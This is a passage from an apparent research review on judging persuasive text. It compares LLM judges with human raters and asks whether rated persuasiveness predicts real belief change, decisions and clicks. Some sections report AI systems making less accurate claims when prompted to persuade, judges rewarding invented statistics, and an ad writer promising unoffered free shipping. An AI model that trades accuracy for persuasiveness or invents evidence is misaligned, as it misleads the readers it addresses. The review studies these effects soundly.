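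Zubiaga and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.88 between JudgeLM's ranking and people's, against 0.50 for BERTScore, the best of the overlap metrics. The 0.88 seems too high. They place the reference replies third in JudgeLM's ranking, but those replies' score of 8.98 is only the sixth highest. Ranking by score gives a Spearman correlation of 0.70. The scores are probably right, because they reproduce the paper's Pearson correlation of 0.73.

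With nine systems, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.07 to 0.93 for JudgeLM's correlation of 0.70 and about −0.25 to 0.87 for BERTScore's 0.50. The tournament is therefore weak evidence that JudgeLM matches raters better than BERTScore does. It is better evidence that JudgeLM could rank machine-written replies, since its correlation over the eight machine systems alone is 0.86.

### Prompts tuned to expert scores

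Hengle and colleagues, whose GPT-4 judge came much closer to expert ratings than any overlap metric, put most of their effort into the prompt. It contains an instruction, a definition of the quality and a list of evaluation steps, such as checking the tone and looking for personal attacks. The model wrote the steps itself, in two phases:

1. The researchers showed it replies that experts had already scored and asked for steps that would lead to those scores. Different examples produced different candidate lists.
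2. They tried each list on 500 expert-scored replies and kept the lists whose scores correlated best with the experts'. They then showed the model the three replies with the largest errors, asked it to revise the steps, and repeated the process.

The table gives the Spearman correlation with expert scores of single replies, averaged over relevance, coherence, aggressiveness and suitableness.

| Judge | No steps | Steps written without calibration | Calibrated steps |
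|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.255 | 0.259 | 0.279 |
| Mistral | 0.310 | 0.348 | 0.344 |
| GPT-4 | 0.433 | 0.527 | 0.575 |

The choice of model mattered far more than calibration, which helped GPT-4 a little and Mistral not at all. On coherence, the calibrated Llama 3 and Mistral judges had correlations of 0.33 and 0.35 with human ratings, no better than ROUGE-2's 0.36.

Hengle and colleagues also had three people rank the replies to each message from best to worst, and compared the rankings using NDCG. This score gives most weight to the top places and equals 1 for a perfect order. All the judges scored between 0.86 and 0.90, which the researchers call exceptional. But NDCG is high for short lists even by chance. If the best of five replies is worth 5 points and the worst 1, the ideal order collects

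$$\frac{5}{\log_2 2}+\frac{4}{\log_2 3}+\frac{3}{\log_2 4}+\frac{2}{\log_2 5}+\frac{1}{\log_2 6}\approx 10.27$$

and a random order collects 8.85 on average, for an NDCG of 0.86. Under that scoring, the judges would be only slightly better than chance. With 4 points for the best and 0 for the worst, chance gives about 0.8.

### Twelve open models against the experts

Alali and colleagues tested language-model judges on the human-written replies that experts had scored in the same dataset. They used 12 open-weight models with 7 to 141 billion parameters and left out closed models such as GPT-4 because others might be unable to replicate the results. Each model scored the four qualities with three prompts: the definition alone, the definition with scored examples, and the definition with questions to work through.

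None of the 144 combinations agreed well with the experts. The highest linearly weighted kappa, which counts small disagreements less than large ones, was 0.19, for Qwen 2.5 72B on coherence. Only 38 combinations beat the level that random scoring would rarely exceed. Four of the models gave every reply a 1 in 47 of their 48 combinations.

The models did better at ordering the replies, with best Spearman correlations of 0.42 for coherence and 0.43 for aggressiveness. A judge can get the order partly right and still have a low kappa if it uses different parts of the scale from the experts. The experts rarely went above 2 for coherence. A judge that gave every reply a 2 would match them on 51% of the replies and have a kappa of 0.

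Asking the models to compare two replies did not reliably help. For pairs of replies to the same message, Qwen 2.5 72B had a kappa of 0.25 when it picked the more coherent reply directly, and 0.35 when it scored each reply separately and the researchers compared the scores.

The most worrying result is that OLMo 2 32B agreed much more with other models than with the experts. On the coherence of paired replies, it had a kappa of 0.76 with Llama 3.3 70B but 0.21 with the experts. On suitableness, its agreement reached 0.75 with another model but never passed 0.04 with the experts.

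This undermines the common safeguard of checking that several model judges agree, as *Deconstructing Stereotypes* did with three small models. Agreement among human raters is useful evidence partly because they make different mistakes. If models share their mistakes, averaging their scores preserves those mistakes, and high agreement makes the scores look more trustworthy than they are.

### Why the results differ

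Hengle et al. and Alali et al. used the same experts' scores and the same four definitions, so their results are easy to compare. The table gives the best Spearman correlation across prompts.

| Quality | GPT-4, machine-written replies | Llama 3 or Mistral, machine-written replies | 12 open models, human-written replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Coherence | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
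| Aggressiveness | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Suitableness | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.05 |

On coherence and aggressiveness, open models did at least as well on human-written replies as on machine-written ones, so GPT-4 leads on coherence mostly because it is a stronger model. The kind of text seems to matter too for relevance and especially for suitableness, the quality on which the experts disagreed most.

GPT-4's figures might not hold for the human-written replies, whose coherence scores have a standard deviation of only 0.62. If the machine-written replies had a standard deviation of 1.2 and a correlation of 0.60, the same amount of random error would give a correlation of about 0.36 on the human-written replies.

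Prompting may explain another part of the gap. Hengle and colleagues found that evaluation steps helped GPT-4 considerably. Alali and colleagues gave their models similar steps but restricted their output to a score, so the models could not write out their reasoning.

All these judges are now old. JudgeLM builds on a 2023 model, GPT-4 dates from the same year, and Alali and colleagues published in November 2026 but tested 2024 models such as Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. None of the counterspeech studies tested a current frontier model, so their low correlations may understate how well today's models match raters.

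### Why rankings hold up better than scores

The level of analysis matters as much for judges as for overlap metrics. The judge that Jones and colleagues tested, for example, matched crowd ratings much better across all replies than within any one model's replies.

In *Validating Automatic Evaluation of Controllable Counterspeech Generation*, Zheng, Ross and Magdy (2026) used smaller classifiers instead of LLM judges. The classifiers were trained on labelled replies to detect what kind of reply a text was, for example whether it denounced the message or showed empathy. Six language models wrote replies, and the researchers compared the classifiers' ranking of the models with a ranking based on two experts' labels.

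The rankings nearly matched for three attributes. Kendall's $\tau$ was 0.97 for denouncing and 0.87 for both factual replies and replies that point out hypocrisy. Six models form 15 pairs, so 0.87 means that 14 pairs were in the same order. The correlations were not significant for empathy or for stance towards the hateful speaker.

A classifier's accuracy on single replies did not predict whether its rankings of systems would match people's. On a scale where 1 is perfect labelling, the hypocrisy classifier scored only 0.64 and the empathy classifier 0.81. Zheng and colleagues conclude that anyone comparing systems should check a classifier's rankings against people's, since its accuracy on single texts may make those rankings look better or worse than they are.

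A simple model explains how a poor judge can rank well. Suppose a share $p$ of a system's replies are convincing. The judge passes a share $s$ of the convincing replies and wrongly passes a share $f$ of the others. The share it passes is then

$$q=p\,s+(1-p)\,f$$

If $s$ is larger than $f$ and both are the same for every system, $q$ rises with $p$, so given enough replies the judge ranks the systems correctly even if it misjudges many individual replies. For example, with $s=0.7$ and $f=0.2$, a system with 60% convincing replies gets $q=0.50$ and one with 50% gets $q=0.45$.

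The ranking can be wrong when the judge makes more mistakes in favour of one system. If the weaker system writes long, confident replies that raise $f$ to 0.4, it gets 0.55 and comes first. Judging more replies cannot correct this. This seems to have happened when JudgeLM judged Llama 2 Chat. It tended to reward replies that opened by refusing to endorse hate speech, even when they offered no counter-argument, and it ranked the system much higher than people did.

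### Tests on persuasiveness itself

In counterspeech studies, language-model judges mostly scored relevance or coherence. In newer studies, they score persuasiveness directly, and the results depend on whether their scores are compared with raters' opinions or with actual changes of mind.

In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people and an LLM judge chose the more persuasive of two arguments. The judge matched the majority of people in 72% of cases. Two people chose the same argument in only 56% (alpha = 0.118), barely more than the 50% expected from guessing. These percentages are not quite comparable, because a majority vote is steadier than one person's choice. A fairer test removes one person and compares both that person and the judge with the remaining raters. The judge matched the remaining raters at least as well as the removed person did in 84% of these comparisons, so it was a reasonable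 substitute for one more crowd worker.

Agreeing with raters as well as another person does is a low bar when raters hardly agree. The bar was higher in *Judge's Verdict* (2025), where the average kappa between people was 0.80. *Judge's Verdict* tested 54 language-model judges, and 27 reached human-level agreement.

Style is easier to judge than effect. In *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025), people and a language-model judge chose which of two research abstracts made stronger claims. They agreed on 88% of pairs, and the overall rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.92. Strong claims, like the persuasive language that Pauli and colleagues asked about, are visible in the text, so a reader can judge them without guessing how anyone will respond.

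The results for legal arguments were more mixed. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments and chose the one in each pair more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs. Both rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest overall, as did the language models that acted as judges in the cases. But the models rated GPT-4o's arguments least persuasive, while neither graduate ranked them last.

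*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) sets the hardest test, because it uses people who really changed their minds. It used 3,016 pairs of replies from Change My View in which the original poster had credited one reply, but not the other, with changing their view. Eight models read each reply separately, played the part of the poster and decided whether the reply would have changed the poster's view. Kappa with the real outcome ranged from 0.08 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.18 for GPT-5.5. Since half the replies had succeeded, the models were right 54% to 59% of the time.

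GPT-5.5 is a 2026 model, so the use of old models is less likely to explain this failure than it might be for the counterspeech results. But the task is also hard for reasons unrelated to the judge, since the models had no information about the poster beyond one post, and some uncredited replies may have contributed to a later change of mind. The study did not ask people to make the same predictions, so the low kappa does not show that human raters would do better.

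Judges can also rank arguments well but score some of them very differently from people. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 models score 631 debate speeches, each already rated by 15 people. The speeches came from eight sources, including expert debaters and the 2019 model GPT-2. For the strongest judges, the Pearson correlation with people's average scores for the eight sources was between 0.85 and 0.92. Yet Qwen 2.5 72B gave GPT-2's speeches about 1.5 out of 5, almost two points below people's average, while scoring the experts' speeches much as people did. A developer who published only texts that scored above 3 would get very different results using Qwen's scores than using people's.

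Even rankings of systems can depend heavily on the test. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* compared 15 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on nine automated tests. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Across the eight tests with reliable scores, the average Spearman correlation between rankings was 0.25, and random error in the scores is unlikely to explain such a low correlation.

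Only some of these tests use an LLM judge. Part of the disagreement arose because models scored zero when they refused manipulative tasks. The kind of task seemed to matter more than the scoring method. According to the paper's review of earlier work, LLM judges that grade arguments agree strongly with people, while methods that measure changes in belief or behaviour have a mixed record.

### Known biases

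JudgeLM's low score for the reference replies seems to come partly from their length. Zubiaga and colleagues found that it favoured longer, more detailed replies, while their annotators preferred shorter, more direct ones. In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), 15 of 21 models preferred the more detailed of two replies, while four of seven people preferred the more direct one. But six of the seven people called the detailed reply more persuasive, and none called the direct one more persuasive, so the disagreement was mostly over how much persuasiveness should count.

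A judge that prefers longer replies is sometimes right. On Change My View, longer replies persuaded more posters, and length was the strongest predictor of success for both the posters and the models. A developer can check a judge for length bias by padding replies without adding content and seeing whether their scores rise.

*PANDA* (2025), which used JudgeLM to build a Chinese counterspeech dataset, found that JudgeLM often scored AI-written replies above the ones people preferred. The human-written replies tended to address the flaw in the hateful message more directly. A judge trained on another model's verdicts may favour text that sounds like that model. This matters most when researchers compare human and machine writing, because the bias would raise only the machine text's scores.

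Zubiaga and colleagues found that JudgeLM gave higher scores to text with specific facts and references to research, although it could not determine whether they were true. Annotators could mark a false claim down. Relying on such a judge would push developers towards systems that invent convincing statistics.

Chen and colleagues found that posters were more likely to credit replies that brought in new material, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the post's wording. The models also gave too much weight to credibility and too little to emotion. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded 42% of posters but only 24% of the models on average, though they were only 1% of all replies.

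The wording of the question can change which kind of error a language-model judge makes. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the poster, it wrongly accepted an unsuccessful reply in 38% of its judgements and wrongly rejected a successful one in 8%. When Chen and colleagues asked it to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, these figures became 9% and 38%, though its overall accuracy hardly changed. All eight models shifted the same way, so a judge's estimate of how many people a text will persuade is almost meaningless unless researchers have checked it against real outcomes.

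Judges that compare two texts may favour one because of its position. Researchers can present each pair in both orders, as *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluator* did for its judge's comparisons. This removes the effect of position but not any preference for length or style, which are the same in either order.

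## Whether rated persuasiveness predicts changed minds, decisions and clicks

Most researchers who collect persuasiveness ratings hope that text rated more convincing will change more minds, but they can check this only by also measuring whether readers change their minds.

### How researchers measure a change

The simplest way to measure whether a text changes minds is to ask for people's opinions before and after they read it. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Singh, Singla and colleagues, 2025) reused data from an Anthropic study of this kind. People marked their view of a social issue on a seven-point scale, from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", read an argument written by AI, and then marked their view again.

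People may also change their answers because they have thought about the question for longer or want to please the researcher. To allow for this, researchers assign some people at random to a control group that reads something unrelated. The effect of the text is then

$$(\text{after}-\text{before})_{\text{readers}}-(\text{after}-\text{before})_{\text{control}}$$

If support for bike lanes rises from 50 to 58 out of 100 among people who read a reply, and from 50 to 53 in the control group, the reply added 8 − 3 = 5 points. With large, randomly assigned groups, researchers can skip the "before" question because the groups start out about equal.

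Other researchers record whether people revise a forecast, delete a post or click on an advertisement. Behaviour is harder to fake than an opinion, but it can be a less direct sign of what people believe. Someone may click out of curiosity and buy nothing. Companies that run websites usually measure clicks with an A/B test, in which they show each visitor one of two versions at random and compare the click-through rates (clicks divided by views).

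### Two correlations that are easy to confuse

Health campaigners had this problem long before language models. They often show draft advertisements to a sample of the audience, ask how effective each one seems, and run the draft with the highest rating.

Early evidence seemed to support using ratings to predict persuasion. In *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007) combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and readers' attitudes, after correcting for unreliable measurement. They concluded that the ratings were useful for planning campaigns.

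In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe compared messages rather than people, using 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had measured both persuasiveness ratings and effects. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58% of pairs, a rate he found was not significantly better than chance. Across 35 studies, the average rank correlation between messages' ratings and their effects was −0.05.

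These two results are compatible because 0.41 describes people and 58% describes messages. In this invented example, three people read appeal A and three others read appeal B. Each person rates the appeal they read from 1 to 7, then rates their willingness to cycle to work on the same scale.

| Reader | Appeal | Rating of the appeal | Willingness to cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | A | 5 | 4 |
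| 3 | A | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | B | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | B | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | B | 2 | 3 |
| **Average** | **A** | **5** | **4** |
| **Average** | **B** | **4** | **5** |

Across the six readers, the correlation between rating and willingness is 0.83. But appeal A has the higher rating and appeal B has the larger effect, so a campaigner who went by ratings would choose the less effective one. The correlation comes almost entirely from differences among people who read the same appeal, which don't help anyone choose between appeals.

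O'Keefe's explanation is that ratings may reflect the reader more than the text. A smoker who has already set a date to quit tends to find anti-smoking advertisements convincing, and is also more likely to quit, even if the advertisements have no effect. He cites several studies that fit this idea. In one, people who had taken an HIV test in the past year rated messages in favour of testing as more effective than people who had never taken one did.

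In *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?*, Dillard and colleagues fitted statistical models to two sets of answers about frightening messages, from 202 and 204 people. The data favoured the view that high ratings lead to attitude change over the reverse. But the data came from a single point in time, so it's hard to rule out that an earlier inclination raised both the rating and the attitude. Randomly assigning people to messages removes that problem when comparing messages, but not when comparing people.

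Ratings may predict persuasion poorly partly because of what they measure. In *The perceived effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a study of 155 students and 100 other people, the ratings combined judgements of a message's overall impact and of its specific attributes. A reader can recognise that a message is well made without knowing whether it will persuade anyone.

### Why 58% is hard to improve on

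One defence of ratings is that the messages in most comparisons hardly differ in persuasiveness. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed research on many kinds of message design choice. The typical difference in persuasiveness was equivalent to a correlation of about 0.10, or roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. The option that was better on average did not reliably win in a new study.

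With such small differences, the experiments that decide which message "really" worked will sometimes pick the wrong one, and even perfect ratings would then seem to fail. Suppose the true gap is a fifth of a standard deviation and 50 people read each message. The experiment picks the better message about 84% of the time. If ratings pick it with probability $a$, and the two kinds of error are unrelated, the share of pairs in which they agree is

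$$0.84\,a+0.16\,(1-a)$$

For this to equal 58%, $a$ must be about 0.62. If the true gap were half as large, the experiment would be right 69% of the time and $a$ would be about 0.71. Noisy experiments can therefore explain some of the poor result, but even with the smaller gap, ratings would be wrong about three times in ten.

A campaigner also loses little by picking the slightly worse of two similar drafts, but mistakes matter more for a developer who uses ratings to choose between dozens of versions of a system over many months.

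Professional experience does not seem to help people much in predicting which messages will persuade. In a study described in AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, political practitioners and members of the public both did barely better than chance at this task, with messages on subjects such as student debt and border security.

Singh and colleagues studied marketers at a large company that had released more than 1,000 advertisements in a year. They treated an advertisement's budget as a sign of the marketers' confidence, and found correlations of 0.04 to 0.21 between budget and measures of the advertisement's performance. The assumption about budget is weak, because a company may spend heavily on an advertisement simply because the product matters to it.

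Campaigners who can't wait to measure real behaviour are better off measuring intentions than collecting ratings. O'Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, compared results within 317 studies and found that messages' relative effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour were very similar. A researcher can therefore show each draft to a different random group and ask what its members now intend to do, which costs little more than asking them to rate the draft.

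### Investors who changed their decisions

Takayanagi, Takamura and colleagues (2025) appear to contradict O'Keefe. In *Can GPT-4 Sway Experts' Investment Decisions?*, they report a high correlation between readers' ratings of financial analyses and the decisions those readers made after reading them.

The 13 participants were eight finance students and five people with more than five years' experience in the finance industry. In each round they read a neutral summary of a company's earnings call, a meeting in which managers discuss results with analysts, and predicted whether the share price would rise or fall over the next three trading days. They then read a second document that took a position on the company, and predicted again. This document was either a professional analyst's report or a text that GPT-4 had written as an analyst or a stock promoter. Participants also scored it from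 1 to 5 on grammar, convincingness, logic and usefulness. They earned more per hour if most of their predictions were right.

Students rated GPT-4's texts as more convincing than the analysts' reports (4.13 and 4.23 for the two kinds of GPT-4 text, against 3.22) and changed their predictions more often after reading them (31.3% against 25.0%). Experts, by contrast, rated the analysts' reports higher (3.48, against 2.80 and 2.95) and changed their predictions more often after reading those (28.3% against 24.7%).

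Takayanagi and colleagues base the "high correlation" on only two comparisons, one for students and one for experts, and give no coefficient. Both comparisons would support the claim by chance one time in four. Neither difference in decisions was statistically significant at the usual level (p = 0.42 for students and 0.095 for experts).

GPT-4's texts weaken the claim further. The table separates those that argued the share price would rise from those that argued it would fall.

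| Readers | GPT-4 wrote as | Convincingness | Changed after a positive text | Changed after a negative text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | analyst | 4.13 | 11.8% | 50.0% |
| Students | promoter | 4.23 | 18.9% | 42.9% |
| Experts | analyst | 2.80 | 13.6% | 16.7% |
| Experts | promoter | 2.95 | 31.8% | 36.4% |

The ratings would not have predicted the study's largest effects. The promotional style roughly doubled the rate at which experts changed their predictions (p = 0.04) but hardly changed their ratings of convincingness (p = 0.65). Experts also changed their minds more often after the promotional texts than after the analysts' reports, although they had rated the reports clearly more convincing. Among students, a negative text was far more likely than a positive one to change a prediction, and the ratings did not reflect that either.

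The design also differs from the experiments that O'Keefe reviewed, in which researchers compare messages on one topic by their effects on readers. Takayanagi and colleagues compared professional reports with machine-written texts, which differ in style, content and expertise, so raters had large differences to notice. The same 13 people made the decisions and rated the texts, and someone who has just changed a prediction may call the text convincing to be consistent. No control group predicted twice without reading a second document, so some changes may have nothing to do with the text. The researchers also chose 75 of 234 document pairs because those pairs had changed a forecasting program's prediction, which probably makes the texts look more influential than usual.

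The participants were right in about 61% of their first predictions and about 45% of their second, so being persuaded did not make them better forecasters. A reader's judgement that an analysis is useful is therefore weak evidence that the analysis helps people predict correctly.

### Replies to real authors of hate speech

Cima and colleagues asked crowd raters whether a reply would persuade the person who wrote a toxic comment, but only that person can answer the question. Bär and colleagues came closer to an answer with a field experiment that checked whether people who had written hateful posts deleted them and whether their later posts were less hateful. Generic warnings worked, but replies tailored to the post did not, and appeals to empathy brought no clear benefit whether generic or tailored.

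Raters would probably have expected the tailored replies to do better, because they address what the author wrote, which is close to how most rating studies define relevance. Tailored replies may also give the author something to argue with, though the experiment did not test that explanation.

The result is limited as evidence on ratings in two ways. The study compares the effects of replies but does not test whether a panel's scores for those replies would have predicted the effects. Also, a user who deletes a post after a warning may be afraid of losing the account, so the warning may have changed the user's behaviour but not their opinion. Whether that counts as persuasion depends on what the counterspeech is for. A platform that wants less abuse may not care, but a rater judging how convincing a reply is can hardly take this fear into account.

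### Advertisements and clicks

Online advertisers can measure effects on a much larger scale than laboratories can. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, generated product titles for an Alibaba shopping platform with several versions of a small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B. They tested each version's titles against human-written ones on a million products for two weeks.

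| How the model produced titles | Products where its title got the higher click rate | Change in overall click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 41.0% | −9.83% |
| Imitating the style of a successful title | 48.7% | −0.6% |
| Trained on the titles with the most clicks | 52.3% | +0.92% |
| Trained on pairs of winning and losing titles | 56.0% | +3.48% |
| The same, giving more weight to large and repeatable wins | 60.2% | +4.76% |

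The percentages in the last column are relative. If 2% of views led to a click before, a gain of 4.76% would raise that to about 2.1%. When the company used the best version for all its traffic, clicks rose 1.11% and revenue per thousand views rose 1.02%. At a 2% click rate, that is 22 extra clicks per 100,000 views, which is worth having on a large platform but too small for any panel of raters to detect.

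Chen, Ren and colleagues describe the human-written titles as stuffed with keywords and hard to read, but titles from a model with a simple prompt still did almost a tenth worse on clicks. A developer who relies on ratings therefore can't assume that a fluent title will also attract clicks. The model beat the human-written titles only after it was trained on clicks.

Clicks are noisy too. At a 2% click rate, a title with 100 views gets about two clicks, so a title with three clicks may well be no better than a title with one. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a true improvement from 2.0% to 2.1% in a single title, a test needs roughly 310,000 views of each version, and few products get that many in two weeks. The researchers trained models on data from products with different numbers of views and tested whether they could pick the better title in well-measured pairs. The model trained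 on products with at most 100 views was right 52.3% of the time, compared with 57.6% for the one trained on products with more than 500 views.

To reduce the noise, they ran a second, identical test in parallel and gave full weight only to titles that won in both.

In one recent study, human grades and advertising revenue both rose. *INTERACTOR* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes the longer descriptions under search advertisements for the search engine Baidu. In an A/B test with over 60 million views, the system raised advertising revenue by 0.74% (95% confidence interval 0.13% to 1.40%). In a separate check, evaluators gave the top grade to 7 percentage points more of its descriptions than of the old system's. This is encouraging, but it is one comparison between two systems, and the evaluators used Baidu's own quality standard, which is broader than persuasiveness.

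### Similar posts with different responses

Singh and colleagues collected the most direct evidence on whether similar texts have similar effects. They searched millions of posts that companies and organisations had published on Twitter and found 1.57 million pairs with nearly the same meaning but very different numbers of likes. In most types of pair, both posts came from the same account within 45 days. For example, Greenpeace New Zealand announced a win for the oceans in a flat sentence that got 14 likes. Eighteen days later, a post on the same theme that opened with "BOOM!" got 356.

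GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, was shown pairs of posts and picked the one with more likes 57% to 58% of the time without examples and up to 62% with ten. Guessing would be right half the time. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on such pairs reached 76% to 81%, so the wording does help predict likes, but GPT-4o made little use of it.

When the only texts to compare are the two posts, overlap scores cannot show which one worked. The F1 versions of ROUGE and BERTScore give the same result whichever text is the reference, so the popular and unpopular posts get the same score when each is compared with the other. For one type of pair, the researchers required a similarity above 0.8 between the two posts, so a metric that measured that similarity would give the failed post a score above 0.8.

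Singh and colleagues also asked models to rewrite an unpopular post, then scored the results with BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, using the popular version as the reference. They also ranked the systems with a trained language model that predicted which texts would get more likes. On the task of rewording posts without images, BLEU-1 ranked eight systems in the same order as this model.

That result is weaker evidence for the overlap metric than it looks, because the judge had learned from the whole dataset, including the popular posts that served as references. A system whose output resembled those posts would therefore score well on both measures, whether or not real readers would like it more. The judge ranked the original unpopular posts below all but one of the eight systems, even though those posts were chosen for their close resemblance to the references.

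Likes are an imperfect measure of persuasion because they come mostly from people who already follow the account, and someone can like a post about climate change without changing their mind about it. The two posts in a pair also appeared on different days to different readers, who were not randomly assigned. The researchers removed news accounts and accounts that posted very often, after which the hour and day of posting explained only 1.3% of the variation in likes. Other factors, such as how widely the platform showed each post, may still have affected the number of likes.

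### Informativeness as a cause

If ratings of persuasiveness predict so little, ratings of another quality might predict more. Informativeness is the best candidate, because there is experimental evidence that information changes minds.

In three experiments with 76,977 participants, Hackenburg and colleagues (*Science*, 2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with people and try to persuade them. Of the instructions they tested, telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, and was 27% more persuasive than a basic instruction to persuade. Across the conditions they tested, the number of checkable claims a model made explained 44% of the differences in persuasion, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more change in opinion. Personalising the message or using a larger model mattered less than how the researchers trained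 and prompted the models.

The instruction was assigned at random, so asking for facts caused the gain. The link with the number of claims is weaker evidence of cause, because models that made more claims may also have differed in confidence, length or focus. A simple experiment could separate these factors by giving randomly assigned groups the same argument with two, five or ten facts, with the shorter versions padded to equal length.

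The researchers checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to concentrate on information. A model that has to produce more and more facts may run out of reliable ones, so this does not mean that false claims persuade better than true ones.

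Like JudgeLM, human raters may reward specific claims without knowing whether they are true. High informativeness ratings may therefore predict persuasion quite well even when a system invents its evidence, so a study that uses these ratings needs to check the claims separately.

Information also isn't sufficient by itself, at least for advertisements, which can evidently be equally informative and still differ a good deal in appeal. Wei and colleagues scored each ad description on whether it contained knowledge relevant to the user's search, and estimated its click rate with a model trained on past clicks. Two of the systems they tried were Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model with access to a search engine and feedback, and a version of their own system trained partly on predicted clicks. The two passed the informativeness test about equally often, in 63% and 64% of cases, but the predicted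 click rate was 6.7% for Gemini's descriptions and 12.3% for those from their own system. The comparison favours their system, because the model that estimated clicks was a larger relative of the one used in training.

The same system shows how accuracy can suffer when clicks are the goal. It writes a draft, then revises it after criticism from other models. The next-to-last drafts had a slightly higher predicted click rate than the final versions (12.5% against 12.4%), but fewer of them were faithful to the advertiser's page (80% against 87%). One draft for an electric piano promised free shipping, which the advertiser's page did not mention, and the system dropped the claim when it revised.
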